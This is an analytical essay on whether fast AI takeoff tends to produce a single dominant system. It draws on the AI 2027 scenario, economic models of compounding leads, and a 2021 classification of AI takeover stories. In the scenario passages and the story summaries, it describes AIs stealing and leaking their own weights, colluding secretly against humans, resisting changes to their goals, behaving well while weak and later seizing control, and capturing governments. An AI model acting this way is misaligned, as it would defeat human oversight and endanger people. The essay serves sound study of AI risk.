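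Meanwhile, OpenBrain's Agent-4 has secretly helped China steal a copy of itself. At DeepCent, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI form something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working as one interdependent organisation so that neither can betray the other. The merger lasts only a few weeks because DeepCent's managers decide to freeze every copy of Agent-4. The two AIs remain allies, but they cannot make their merger permanent while humans still control the computers.

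Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries. It is still one system however many governments run it, because it has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals. The world could still look much more multipolar, with many governments appearing to run their own advanced AI.

### Counting the parties to a bargain

Suppose two AIs do reach a bargain that neither can break. People disagree about whether this leaves one dominant agent or two.

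One view is that two AIs with different values still count as two, however well they cooperate. Another is that the number of agents matters mainly because of the danger of conflict, so two AIs that can no longer fight are effectively one. Similarly, other countries usually treat the United States as a single actor, even though its more than 330 million people want different things.

The number of dominant systems depends on the terms of the treaty. If each AI keeps its own data centres and weapons, and the treaty only makes attacks impossible, neither can overrule the other and both are dominant. If they hand their power to a new AI that enforces the treaty, that AI is the only dominant system.

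The old AIs may continue to exist in the second case. A reader's comment under *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes an arrangement of this kind from the scenario's ending. Consensus-1 rules the Earth and limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and China's Deep-2 to 50%, with human institutions distributing the rest. Although Agent-4 and Deep-2 have different goals and together own most of the resources, Consensus-1 is the only dominant system because its robotic police force can stop either of them from taking more. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 could rewrite Consensus-1 whenever they both agreed, they would have joint control instead, and neither could overrule the other.

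Humans might face something like a single power in any of these arrangements. Some people who think several AIs could survive a takeoff still expect them to cooperate well enough that humans could not play them off against each other. The European colonial powers, for example, often fought one another and still conquered much of the world. In the race ending, the AIs agree to support each other against the humans at least several months before Consensus-1 replaces them, so the merger makes little difference to the humans' position.

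The three ways of counting give different results for the flash economy and the race ending.

| | AIs whose goals shape the outcome | Dominant systems | Could humans play the AIs off against each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash economy, after the territory is divided | Three | Three, while their defences hold | Perhaps, since the DAOs still prepare for war |
| *AI 2027* race ending, 2028 | Two | Two at most | Probably not, because the AIs have a secret agreement |
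| *AI 2027* race ending, after the merger | Two | One | No |

The entry for 2028 is "two at most" because it is unclear when either AI becomes impossible to remove. At the end of 2027, humans could probably still have shut Agent-5 down. The last row has two AIs in the first column because Consensus-1 serves the interests of both the AIs it came from, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note.

If the DAOs in the flash economy had built a common enforcer to guard their borders, that scenario would also end with one dominant system, even though three owners would still divide the planet. If the AIs in the race ending had signed a treaty but kept their own hardware, that fast takeoff would have left two dominant systems. They build a successor instead, so the ending fits "fast leads to one", but not for Bostrom's reason. OpenBrain's AI never shuts out its rival, and the rival's goals still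 help shape what happens afterwards.

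## Can a slow takeoff end with one dominant system?

A slow takeoff gives rivals years to copy the leader, raise money and prepare defences. One system can still dominate, but only if the leader keeps growing faster than its rivals or something other than competition reduces their number. Either could happen without a sudden jump in capability. A project could use its profits to outgrow the others, or a small group or an AI could take control of a powerful institution. Governments could merge the projects. A takeoff that began slowly could also speed up smoothly near the end.

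### Outgrowing every rival

An AI company that earns more can buy more computing power, train a better model with it, and then earn even more. As long as it reinvests the money, it can pull ahead while selling its technology freely, unlike the leader in Kokotajlo's argument, which pulls ahead by hoarding ideas.

The research organisation Epoch AI explains why doubling computing power could more than double output. A company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a more efficient one. If the new model gets 20% more work out of each chip, output rises by a factor of 2.4. Prices might fall as output rises, which would cancel some of the gain.

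Ordinary companies have economies of scale too, but they tend to stop growing at a certain size. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, attributes this to the cost of coordinating people. Managers have to monitor staff whose interests differ from the company's and who have reasons to hide information. These costs rise faster than the number of people. If all the workers were copies of an AGI that shared the chief executive's goals, most of these costs would disappear. Wei Dai sees no reason, judging by efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thinks some countries may realise this and put all their productive resources under state ownership and the control of one AGI, which would let them outcompete countries that refused.

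*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) supports part of this with a theoretical model of firms. In the model, making a given mix of workers more competent doesn't change firms' preferred size, because that size depends on how well the workers coordinate.

But cheaper coordination might make firms larger without making them limitless. Suppose a firm with *n* workers has costs per worker of

*F*/*n* + *cn*,

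where *F* is a fixed cost, such as training a model, and *c* reflects the difficulty of coordination. Costs are lowest when *n* is √(*F*/*c*), so if AI cuts *c* by 99%, the best size grows only tenfold. For one firm to run the world economy most cheaply, *c* would have to fall almost to zero and no other cost of size could replace it. Other costs are easy to imagine. One AI running everything might have fewer new ideas than many different AIs, and a single flaw could affect every industry at once.

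The efficiency of organising an economy around a single system doesn't determine which system wins. If several countries have similar AI, each can reorganise its own economy this way, which would leave one giant system per country. For one of them to outcompete the rest, it would need another advantage, such as better AI or more resources.

Evidence from the AI industry is mixed. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) find significant economies of scale in building large AI models. They worry that the market could tip towards one company, or that AI companies could combine with their suppliers and customers. They add that if AI could do all human work, the market for these models would be the entire economy.

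Yet competition increased while the paper was being written. The first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a large lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had beaten the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and Meta was giving its own models away.

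Strong economies of scale can coexist with fierce competition, at least while investors are willing to fund new entrants. Competition could weaken if entry becomes much more expensive. If the cost of a competitive model rose tenfold with each generation, a project that costs one billion dollars today would cost a trillion after three generations, and few investors could afford to fund another competitor.

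A company can have a very large market share without being dominant. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, because an efficient firm can win a large share of a competitive market. A company with 90% of AI sales could lose its customers to a better product, and a government could break it up or seize its data centres.

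### When does a lead grow instead of fading?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead entrenches itself. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one that economic feedback keeps widening until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time to matter. A leader can have this advantage without being able to conquer anyone.

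The model compares two economies. It tracks the gap in the quality of their AI (*x*), the gap in how widely they deploy it (*z*) and the gap in their computing hardware (*h*). All three are logarithms, so a gap of zero means the economies are equal. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*ₓ*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *λ*_z *z* + *ρx*

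The two *λ* terms are how fast each gap would grow or shrink by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying. *β* is how much the leader's AI improves from the data and experience that wider deployment brings, and *ρ* is how much better AI increases deployment. Even if both *λ* terms are negative, the lead grows when

*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z.

For example, suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01, and two equal gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, and the gaps grow by about 10% a year. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel, and it doesn't require AI that improves itself.

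If hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy AI any faster than it can build data centres. It can still pull ahead by spending its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. When capital adjusts quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if

*βμ* > *λ*ₓ(*λ*_h + *μ*),

where *μ* is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware and *λ*_h is the hardware gap's own rate of change. Sytsma lets *μ* range from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. If the quality and hardware gaps each fade by 20% a year and *β* is 0.5, the lead grows only when *μ* is above about 0.057, or nearly 6% of GDP. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of GDP in late 2025. With these values, a lead would fade at that level of investment but grow if the leader mobilised for AI as countries do for war.

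Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years, and each run covered twenty years.

| Result after twenty years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead is fading | 21% |
| The lead is growing, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

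In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower, so a growing lead can remain small for decades. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often leads faded.

About 96% of the hundredfold gaps arose in runs where better AI directly helped the leader improve its AI faster than the follower. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold gap without this effect. But takeoff in the runs with this effect could still be slow, so these results don't show that a slow takeoff rarely leaves one winner. Sytsma classes a run as an "intelligence explosion" whenever *λ*ₓ is above zero, however slightly, and these runs took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap.

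The 51% depends heavily on the assumed chance that a lead in AI reinforces itself, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma drew *λ*ₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which makes it positive in about five eighths of runs. Roughly 78% of those runs ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

The model also keeps the rate at which followers catch up constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster the further behind they were, the gaps that grow forever in the model would level off at a large but finite size. The competitors in the model are economies, each of which could contain several rival AI systems. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become political or military control.

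### Capturing an institution

A project that can take control of a government doesn't have to outgrow it. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argues that what matters is which abilities an AI needs to take over and how good it has to be at them. A small edge in one offensive ability could be enough if attacking is easier than defending.

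In his example, an AI is very good at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate society, then takes over what remains using drone factories it bought legally.

An AI that released a plague would have to be able to rebuild afterwards. If it depended on power plants that people run, the plague would cut off its own electricity. A reader of Sotala's post pointed out that this obstacle shrinks as infrastructure becomes more automated, so an AI in a slow takeoff might wait. But its rivals would have automated infrastructure too, and a plague would not kill them. Sotala's example is therefore a better explanation of how an AI could defeat humanity than of how it could defeat other AIs.

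A captured institution keeps working, so nothing needs to be rebuilt. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff scenarios, lists influencing policymakers as one way an AI could gain power outside the market. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo suggested that a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to "puppet" the US government.

One system could become dominant gradually. Suppose a government uses one company's AI first to draft reports, then to analyse intelligence, and finally to plan military operations. Officials would still sign every order, but they might no longer be able to check the advice behind it. Whoever controlled the AI's goals would then control many of the government's decisions. Nuclear deterrence would not stop them, because they would control the weapons instead of having to defeat them.

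Small groups have gained control of much larger institutions before. In 1757, Britain's East India Company defeated the much larger army of the ruler of Bengal, after conspiring with one of his commanders. In 1765, it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for the armies that conquered much of India over the following decades. The company started out far weaker than the states around it and never had a sudden leap in ability. However, it relied on British ships and soldiers, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

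Japan's shoguns were military rulers who governed in the emperor's name for most of the period from 1192 to 1868. Their example suggests that an institution can appear to be in charge for centuries while someone else makes the decisions. But several families held the position in turn, with long civil wars in between, so ruling through the emperor did not protect any one family from its rivals.

Neither case left one power in control of the world. An AI that captured one government would still have to defeat or capture the others. It would have an advantage over the East India Company, because copies with the same goals could work inside many governments at once. The company's officers often put their own profits first.

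The main obstacle to one system becoming dominant is that other AIs might detect its attempt to gain control. If a government bought its AI from several companies, each system could check the others' work and report such attempts. A slow takeoff gives people more time to set up these checks, but also more time to become dependent on a single supplier.

### Merging the projects on purpose

Governments could also reduce the number of projects by nationalising AI companies, forcing them to merge, or agreeing to build advanced AI in a single joint project. The same policies might slow AI down. For instance, inspectors could demand long safety tests, and one project would be easier to supervise than twenty. Government intervention would then cause both the slow takeoff and the reduction to one project.

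A slow takeoff may not lead to many dominant systems, because extra time helps rivals only if governments let them use it. But nationalisation alone would leave one project per country, and reducing those to a single project would take a treaty or a conquest. Even a single project could build several AIs with different goals. If the governments in charge could still switch off all of them, no AI system would be dominant.

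*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, combines a slowdown with an attempt to keep several projects going. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a verified slowdown with "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI gradually. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except their model weights. In his Lawfare interview, he ranked concentration of power second, after loss of control, among the problems the plan is meant to solve.

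If the plan in *AI 2040* worked, it would probably keep the leading projects close together. In Gan's model of diffusion, if the slowdown halved the difference between two projects' own research speeds and transparency doubled the rate of diffusion, the gap between them would settle at a quarter of its former size. So the plan, if it worked, would not leave one dominant system, and it might leave none, because people would have ten more years to learn how to control AI.

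A takeoff slowed by treaty could still end with one dominant system if the treaty failed. One reader of the announcement said that its authors expect the slowdown to break down eventually and the race to resume. Another noted that in the scenario most progress comes from more computing power, while the treaty holds back better algorithms. If a project then secretly discovered a much better algorithm, it would have far more hardware to run it on than a project would today, so its capability could rise very quickly after years of slow progress.

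A third reader worried that researchers could publish an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres much less useful. That reader also wanted to restrict the spread of AI research, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Someone else replied that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm and could secretly run their own superintelligences.

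Enforcement is another possible route to a single system. A body that could detect and stop every unauthorised AI project worldwide would already have much of the power of a singleton. If governments handed its work to an AI they could no longer overrule, that AI would be the dominant system.

### A slow start with a fast finish

A takeoff can be slow for years and then speed up so much that a small lead becomes a large one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that even if several transformative AIs appear at once, small differences between them would probably compound through self-improvement and added computing power, and one might eventually dominate the rest.

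Automating research could have this effect even without a sudden breakthrough. Suppose AI does a share *s* of AI research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If the leader automates another 10% of the work each year and its rival stays one year behind, their speeds change as follows.

| Year | Work automated by leader | Work automated by rival | Leader's research speed | Rival's research speed | Ratio |
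|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 80% | 70% | 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 89% | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

Automation rises steadily throughout, and the rival stays exactly one calendar year behind the leader. In the first nine years, the leader makes as much progress as humans would have made in about 23 years at their old pace. It makes that much again in the next eleven months, and its advantage over the rival grows from 7 years' worth of progress at the old human pace to 24.

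This casts doubt on the claim that a slow takeoff leaves many systems. The two projects would have similar ability in year 8, but two years later the leader could be far enough ahead to shut out its rival, if it can carry out an attack within its one-year lead.

Whether this example is a slow takeoff depends on the definition. If AI reaches roughly human level in year 9, Bostrom would say the takeoff lasted about a year, or less if full automation leads to superintelligence almost immediately. By Christiano's economic test, the same ten years could be a slow takeoff, because AI might already have transformed the economy before the fast finish.

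Someone who believes that slow takeoffs end with many systems could avoid the problem by calling any takeoff with a fast finish "fast". But the claim would then be much less useful for prediction, because nobody could be sure that a takeoff was slow until it was nearly over. Even then, outsiders might not notice it speeding up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI progress could speed up inside laboratories before it has much effect on the economy.

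### What could keep rivals in the race?

Antitrust law is the most direct response to a company that is outgrowing its competitors. A court could split the company up or stop it from buying chip makers and other suppliers. Antitrust law would be less useful against the other routes to dominance, since a captured government is unlikely to enforce the law against whoever controls it. Even an independent government might protect a dominant domestic company if it feared falling behind another country.

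Open models help rivals catch up because anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Rivals then need to match only the leader's progress since the last open release. *Paths to singleton* adds that renting out an AI could have nearly the same effect as sharing it, because rivals with enough money could use the rented AI to build their own.

But a project has a commercial reason to share its AI only while selling it earns more than keeping it. *Paths to singleton* describes a point at which the leader's best investment becomes improving its own AI. If that investment also had increasing returns, the leader could put all its resources into self-improvement and become impossible to catch. Sharing AI for years beforehand would not prevent this, although the leader would face stronger rivals.

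Diminishing returns could stop the leader from pulling away. *Paths to singleton* compares AI research to finding small savings in a restaurant. A saving of half a cent per sale isn't worth a specialist's time in one restaurant, but it is in a chain with thousands of branches. If AI research works like this, each project stops when further progress costs more than it earns, and the others catch up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that an intelligence explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find, or if shortages of people, computing power or data break the feedback loop. But some of these shortages might be temporary, because a richer economy can pay for more computing power and data.

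Finally, rivals could act together to hold the leader back. Sytsma tested two such policies on the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, restarting each run from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower. In one policy, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. In the other, the follower limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

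| Policy | AI does not reinforce its own lead | AI reinforces its own lead |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and supply chains, medium strength | 68% | 6% |
| Restrict chips and supply chains, strong | 93% | 12% |
| Limit foreign use, medium strength | 15% | Under 1% |
| Limit foreign use, strong | 19% | Under 1% |

The first column comes from only about 80 runs, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not be able to impose such restrictions without allies. Rivals did better if they acted sooner. Strong restrictions on chips and supply chains prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the second column if they began early enough. In a slow takeoff, rivals may have years to act, but during those years they may see little reason to start a costly trade war with a leader that is only slightly ahead.

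## Why do classifications of AI threats list speed and number separately?

Listing speed and number separately lets a classification include AI catastrophe scenarios in which a fast takeoff produces several dominant systems or a slow takeoff produces only one. A single variable that paired fast takeoff with one dominant system and slow takeoff with several would leave out both.

A 2021 classification of AI takeover stories keeps the two apart. It covers seven stories that were prominent at the time, and finds that three variables are enough to tell them apart:

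- **Speed** is whether AI capability makes a sudden jump in a very short time, far above what past progress would suggest.
- **Number** is whether one AI system takes over or many do.
- **Alignment** is which unwanted goals the AIs have. In *outer* misalignment, developers train an AI towards the wrong goal and it learns that goal. In *inner* misalignment, the AI picks up some other goal during training.

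### Seven stories in four cells

| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Brain in a box (two variants) | Flash economy |
| Slow | Soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage | *What failure looks like*, part 1; *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; Production Web; *What failure looks like*, part 2 |

In "brain in a box", the story most people remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. The story has an outer-misaligned variant and an inner-misaligned one. In Critch's flash economy, AI-run organisations divide up the planet. The slow story with one winner is Kokotajlo's.

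The remaining four stories differ mainly in the AIs' goals. In part 1 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AIs do jobs such as policing by improving whatever is easy to measure, like the number of reported crimes, and people gradually lose influence to them. In his *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AIs try to make the world look good to the people judging it, and eventually find it easiest to seize the cameras and other sensors. In Critch's Production Web, AIs maximise output until they use up the water and oxygen people need. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, AIs acquire goals that nobody chose, behave well while they are weak, and take control during a crisis such as a war.

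Five of the seven stories fit the usual pairing of a fast takeoff with one dominant AI system and a slow takeoff with many. The flash economy and Kokotajlo's story are the exceptions.

The columns count how many systems take power from humans, which may differ from how many end up dominant. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the AIs gain influence gradually, with no clear point of no return. One of them might later remove the others, so a slow takeoff that began with many systems could end with one.

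### Why five out of seven is not a probability

The 71% in the table is the share of stories that fit the usual pairing, not the chance that the pairing is right. That share depends on how the stories are counted. If the two variants of the brain in a box are counted separately, six out of eight stories fit, or 75%. If the three slow stories about outer misalignment are counted as one, three out of five fit, or 60%. The table also reflects what a few people chose to write about, since Christiano wrote three of the seven stories and Critch wrote two.

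*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives some idea of how likely researchers thought a few of these stories were. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020, 75 replied. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and divide 100% among five explanations and an "other" option.

| Explanation | Average probability |
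|---|---|
| Brain in a box | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% |
| War or deliberate misuse (two options) | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The median respondent gave the first three rows a total of 50%. Some of the "other" answers were variations on those three stories, so the 2021 classification estimates the share covered by all seven stories at between 50% and 75%, probably closer to 50%.

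On average, respondents thought the slow stories with many systems were about twice as likely as the fast story with one system. But this doesn't show how strongly they thought speed and number were linked, because the survey had no option for a fast takeoff with many systems or a slow takeoff with a single dominant system. Anyone who expected either had to put it under "other".

The survey also asked only about catastrophes, and some kinds of takeoff may be more likely than others to cause one. Suppose 10% of possible takeoffs are fast with one dominant system, and 60% of those end in catastrophe. Suppose 60% are slow with many dominant systems, and 10% of those end in catastrophe. Both kinds would then cause the same number of catastrophes, although the second is six times as common.

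Respondents also disagreed widely. Every option got at least 70% from at least one respondent, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. One of the organisers later acknowledged that the options may have overlapped. The answers predate ChatGPT by more than two years, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### What a single scale would hide

If a classification used one scale from "fast with one system" to "slow with many", the flash economy and Kokotajlo's story would both fall somewhere in the middle, even though they are opposites in both speed and number. A reader might mistake them for medium-speed takeoffs with a few systems each.

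Combining speed and number into one category would be a serious mistake for anyone choosing policies, because openness about research makes the flash economy more likely and Kokotajlo's story less likely. The flash economy requires somebody to share a breakthrough, so keeping the breakthrough secret would prevent it, though secrecy might produce a brain in a box instead. Kokotajlo's story requires one project to gain a strong lead, which sharing research would make harder.

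A follow-up to the 2021 classification compares what else would have to be true for each story to happen.

| Kind of story | What people do | Competitive pressure to use AI | What the AIs must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one system | Build an AI and perhaps release it | Matters little after release | Take over from almost nothing |
| Fast, many systems | Build AIs and share the breakthrough | Enough for the first release | Take over from a strong position, after building their own infrastructure |
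| Slow, many systems | Keep deploying AIs for years, usually despite warning signs | Mostly strong | Take over from a strong position, or simply receive more and more power |
| Slow, one system | Concentrate research in one project | A race between projects | Defeat humans and rival AIs with the resources of one project |

The biggest difference is between the fast and the slow stories. In a slow takeoff, people have years to notice that something is wrong, so the writer has to explain why they keep using AI. The reason is usually competition, because a company or country that stopped would fall behind. The writer of a fast story can skip this explanation, because people have little time to react. But the AI has to be more capable, especially if it starts without factories, weapons or money.

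People have different chances to intervene in each story. In the brain-in-a-box story, the outcome depends almost entirely on the decision to build the AI and, if it can't escape by itself, the decision to release it. In the slow stories, governments could weaken the competitive pressure, for example by agreeing on common safety rules, and developers could correct misbehaving AIs as they went along. But those corrections might make matters worse if they fixed only the visible problems and encouraged people to hand over more power.

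Speed alone would still not predict the last column well. Takeoff is slow in Kokotajlo's story, but the winning AI needs more ability than the AIs in the other slow stories because it has to defeat advanced rivals as well as people. The AIs in the flash economy take off quickly, but they have built their own industry by the time they take over.

Keeping the variables separate also makes it easier to invent new stories by changing one assumption at a time. For example, the follow-up takes the slow story with one winner and greatly lowers the ability needed for a takeover. An AI that is only slightly better than its rivals overall can then take over if it has one very good trick, such as manipulating people or hacking computers. Watching for a project with a large research lead would not help much to prevent this, so prevention would mean protecting against that trick.

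Listing them separately also makes gaps easier to see. Speed, number and the two kinds of misalignment give eight combinations, and none of the seven stories describes a fast takeoff by many inner-misaligned AIs. That could happen if a leaked training method produced dozens of powerful AIs within weeks, each with a goal that nobody chose.

### Schemes that join speed and number

Some classifications describe whole futures instead of separate variables. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a Japanese paper from 2018, describes four:

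- In the **singleton** scenario, one AI improves itself as if there were no upper limit until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
- In the **multipolar** scenario, something outside the technology, such as a treaty, stops AIs from improving before any of them gets that far.
- In the **ecosystem** scenario, AIs reach a limit on their performance before any of them can dominate, and many of them come to depend on each other.
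- In the **upper-bound** scenario, AI never learns to operate without human instructions.

In this classification, the number of systems depends on whether self-improvement continues to completion. It has no obvious place for the flash economy, where several AIs far exceed human abilities and then divide the planet among themselves, or for an AI that takes control of a government without improving itself much.

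Takahashi links the number of dominant AI systems to how far self-improvement goes, not to how long it takes. An AI that improved without limit over thirty years would have a slow takeoff and could still become a singleton.

The scheme suits Takahashi's purpose, which is to find out what could prevent a singleton. He identifies six constraints, including the time physical experiments take and the speed of light. An AI spread across the planet has to wait at least 0.07 seconds for a signal from the other side. Another constraint is that a small advantage in predicting what rivals will do may help very little, since many prediction problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If looking one step further ahead doubles the work, an AI with a thousand times as much computing power as its rival can look only about ten steps further. He concludes that an AI would need orders of magnitude more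 computing power than any other to be safe from being outsmarted.

Takahashi also assumes that inventions spread after a certain time and that differences in power eventually even out. Even so, an AI that gained a large lead by luck could become a singleton if it made the lead decisive before its rivals caught up. Whether it could do so depends on how fast it progresses compared with how fast they recover. Takahashi therefore distinguishes speed from number in his reasoning, though not in his list of outcomes.

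A scenario can start with a self-improving AI and leave open how many systems result. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes one in which people build an AI that can improve itself, and its improvements lead to a takeoff that produces "one or more" superintelligences. These then gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Several AIs could have that advantage over humans even if none of them had it over the others.

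Treating speed and number as a single variable can also make it hard to change your mind about only one of them. One person who works on AI risk had for years expected a fast takeoff and therefore a unipolar world, and had planned for that. Later, half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, this person was much less sure what to do. Someone replied that people often lump together three separate claims: that takeoff will be slow with many systems, that AI will be built with current methods, and that it will arrive soon. Evidence for a slow takeoff is a reason to plan for having more time, but it leaves open whether one project could outgrow the rest during that time.

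Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates takeoff into even more parts. Besides fast and discontinuous takeoffs, he distinguishes three other variants:

- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else.
- An intelligence explosion involves AI speeding up AI progress in a feedback loop.
- Recursive self-improvement involves one particular AI repeatedly improving itself.

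A takeoff could be fast without having any of the other four features. For instance, if the world already had a lot of spare computing power, AI could advance quickly as developers learned to use that power, even if no group were far ahead and no AI were improving itself.

Carlsmith assumes none of the five, because he thinks AI could permanently disempower humanity without them. He points out that chimpanzees have little control over their own fate even though no single human rules the world. His argument depends on whether humans lose power, and they could lose it as thoroughly to many competing AIs as to one. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022.

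This is a good reason to leave speed and number out of an argument about risk to humans, but it isn't evidence that the two are unrelated. Someone could accept everything Carlsmith says about risk and still be almost certain that a fast takeoff would leave one dominant system.

### The case against separate axes

The main danger of a two-by-two table is that all four cells look equally likely. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, the earlier example of a common cause gives these probabilities:

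| | One dominant system | Several |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 41% | 9% |
| Slow takeoff | 9% | 41% |

The two unusual combinations have a total probability of 18%. A reader who saw the table without numbers might assume it was 50%, and a research organisation that divided its work evenly among the cells would devote half its effort to them. That might still be worthwhile if others had neglected them, but the organisation should make that choice deliberately.

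Each separate variable also at least doubles the number of possible combinations. The 2021 classification mentions six more variables, including how similar the AIs are and whether they cooperate. If each of the nine variables had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, too many to examine. One way to keep a classification usable is to join variables that nearly always go together.

The classification leaves out two variables, how generally capable the AIs are and how far they can pursue long-term plans, because they are the same in all seven stories. It lists speed and number separately because two of the stories depart from the usual pairing of the two.

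Stating the correlation solves the first problem. CeSIA lists speed and polarity separately but says that a fast takeoff might be more likely to become unipolar. It also names other influences on polarity, such as how openly researchers share their work and whether regulation limits the concentration of power. A scheme that combined speed and number would have no way to describe a fast takeoff in which open research kept several systems in power.

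The people who wrote the 2021 classification did not treat speed and number as independent either. One of them commented that a faster takeoff probably makes several dominant systems less likely, because diffusion would not speed up as much as AI research. The size of the effect was highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large an advantage an AI would need to dominate. It may need a large share of the world's resources, but Hitler controlled almost nothing in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later, so a small starting advantage might be enough. Not knowing the advantage needed makes the number of dominant systems hard to predict at any takeoff speed.

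Authors can also attach probabilities to the combinations. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this for different variables. It gives one probability that transformative AI arrives, a second that AI takes over if it arrives, and a third that its goals conflict with humanity's if it takes over. Multiplying the three gives the chance of a misaligned takeover. For speed and number, an author would need three probabilities to fill in all four cells: that takeoff is fast, that one system dominates if takeoff is fast, and that one system dominates if it is slow. If the author thought speed and number were perfectly linked, two of the cells would contain 0%.

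### A sudden jump or a short takeoff?

In the 2021 classification, "speed" means discontinuity. The follow-up describes the same slow stories as happening over years and the fast ones over a much shorter period, which is closer to takeoff speed as used here.

The difference matters most for Kokotajlo's story. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with no sudden jump. If the Industrial Revolution lasted about eighty years, from 1760 to 1840, the equivalent AI takeoff would last between about ten months and eight years. The story counts as slow in the 2021 classification at either speed.

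If speed is measured by duration, the eight-year version is still slow, but the ten-month version is fast. The ten-month version would then move into the same cell as the brain in a box, and six of the seven stories would fit the usual pairing instead of five. The flash economy would be the only remaining exception.

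## What evidence would show that speed and number are linked, or that they are not?

Nobody has observed a takeoff, but AI companies are already competing, and progress has sped up at least once since 2023. If faster progress favours a single winner, the leader's advantage should grow when progress speeds up. Testing this requires knowing how fast AI is improving, how far ahead the leader is, and how long its rivals take to catch up.

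### How fast is AI improving?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. It later estimated a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

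Those figures leave out models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes some of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

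Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main evidence, which is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is cautious partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

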